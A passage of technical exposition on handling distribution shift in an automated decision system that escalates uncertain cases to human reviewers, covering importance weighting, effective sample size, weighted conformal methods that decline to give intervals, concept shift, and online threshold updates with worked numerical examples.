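The error model's estimate for a given demand doesn't need this correction if its kernel is suitable, because $f$ hasn't changed. The weights matter for quantities that depend on the mix of cases, such as the overall error rate or a conformal threshold. Reviewed cases may differ from new ones because the inputs have shifted and because of how people chose cases for review. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) correct for both when estimating how a predictor will perform in a new setting. On intensive-care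 records, their estimates were closer to the true loss than those from methods that corrected for only one. Their method assumes that the choice of cases to label depended only on recorded features.

Large weights leave little usable evidence. A common measure of how much remains is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$. With 20 cold days in a record of 100, the weights above give an effective sample size of 50. With only two cold days, each would get a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be 5.5. With no cold days, weighting would fail entirely, as it does for cases with no chance of review.

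Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted conformal method that gives no interval when the weighted evidence can't support one. An oversight system could send such cases to a person. On the five datasets where test cases lay beyond the training range, the method gave no interval for an average of 98% of test cases. Declining these cases is reasonable, but reviewing them all could overwhelm a team. Under milder shifts with overlapping inputs, the method still gave no interval for 76% of cases on a small yacht dataset, where the effective sample size was 7. More accurate weights didn't help, since on the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact weights, the method declined 28% of cases with those weights and 26% with estimated ones.

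Reweighting can't correct for a concept shift, in which the same input comes to have a different correct output. In the heating network, the old residuals at 200 kW are all wrong after the pipe damage, so no weighting of them gives the right one. On the air-quality data, the weighted method covered 95% of the winter hours for which it gave an interval, but it declined to give one for 68% of the hours and had no guarantee for the rest. Its effective sample size was only 33, so the winter inputs must have differed noticeably from the earlier ones as a group, even though each feature stayed almost entirely within its old range. The winter therefore combined a covariate shift with a concept shift, and part of the method's success may come from declining the less familiar hours.

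### Adjusting the threshold as errors arrive

*Online conformal methods* make no assumption about how conditions change. They adjust a threshold after each true answer, an approach that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. In a simple version for escalation, the system acts only when its confidence exceeds $\lambda_t$, and afterwards updates

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(e_t-\epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target error rate, $\eta$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the final decision was wrong and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.02, a mistake raises the threshold by 0.019 and a correct decision lowers it by 0.001. Adding up the updates over $T$ cases gives

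$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \epsilon + \frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta T}$$

If reviewers are always right, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because once it passes 1 every case goes to a person and the mistakes stop. If the threshold also starts at zero or higher, the average error rate over 10,000 cases can therefore exceed 5% by at most about half a percentage point, however the inputs or the answers change.

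This limits the average error rate over time but not the risk at each moment. An error rate of zero for ten months and 30% for two months also averages 5% over a year. If the threshold is 0.75 when a sudden change makes the system give wrong answers with a reported confidence of 95%, it takes at least 11 mistakes to raise the threshold far enough to stop them. CARE's guarantee applies at every step, but only while conditions stay the same.

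The update also needs the true answer for every case, including those nobody reviewed. An analyser beside the air-quality sensor provided these answers. Lawal and colleagues suggest using the data to test how few labels an online method needs to recover after a change, but they leave that question open. An organisation that relies on reviewers would have to estimate the missing errors from random audits. With a 2% audit rate, each mistake found would count as 50, so the threshold would either move in large jumps or adapt slowly.
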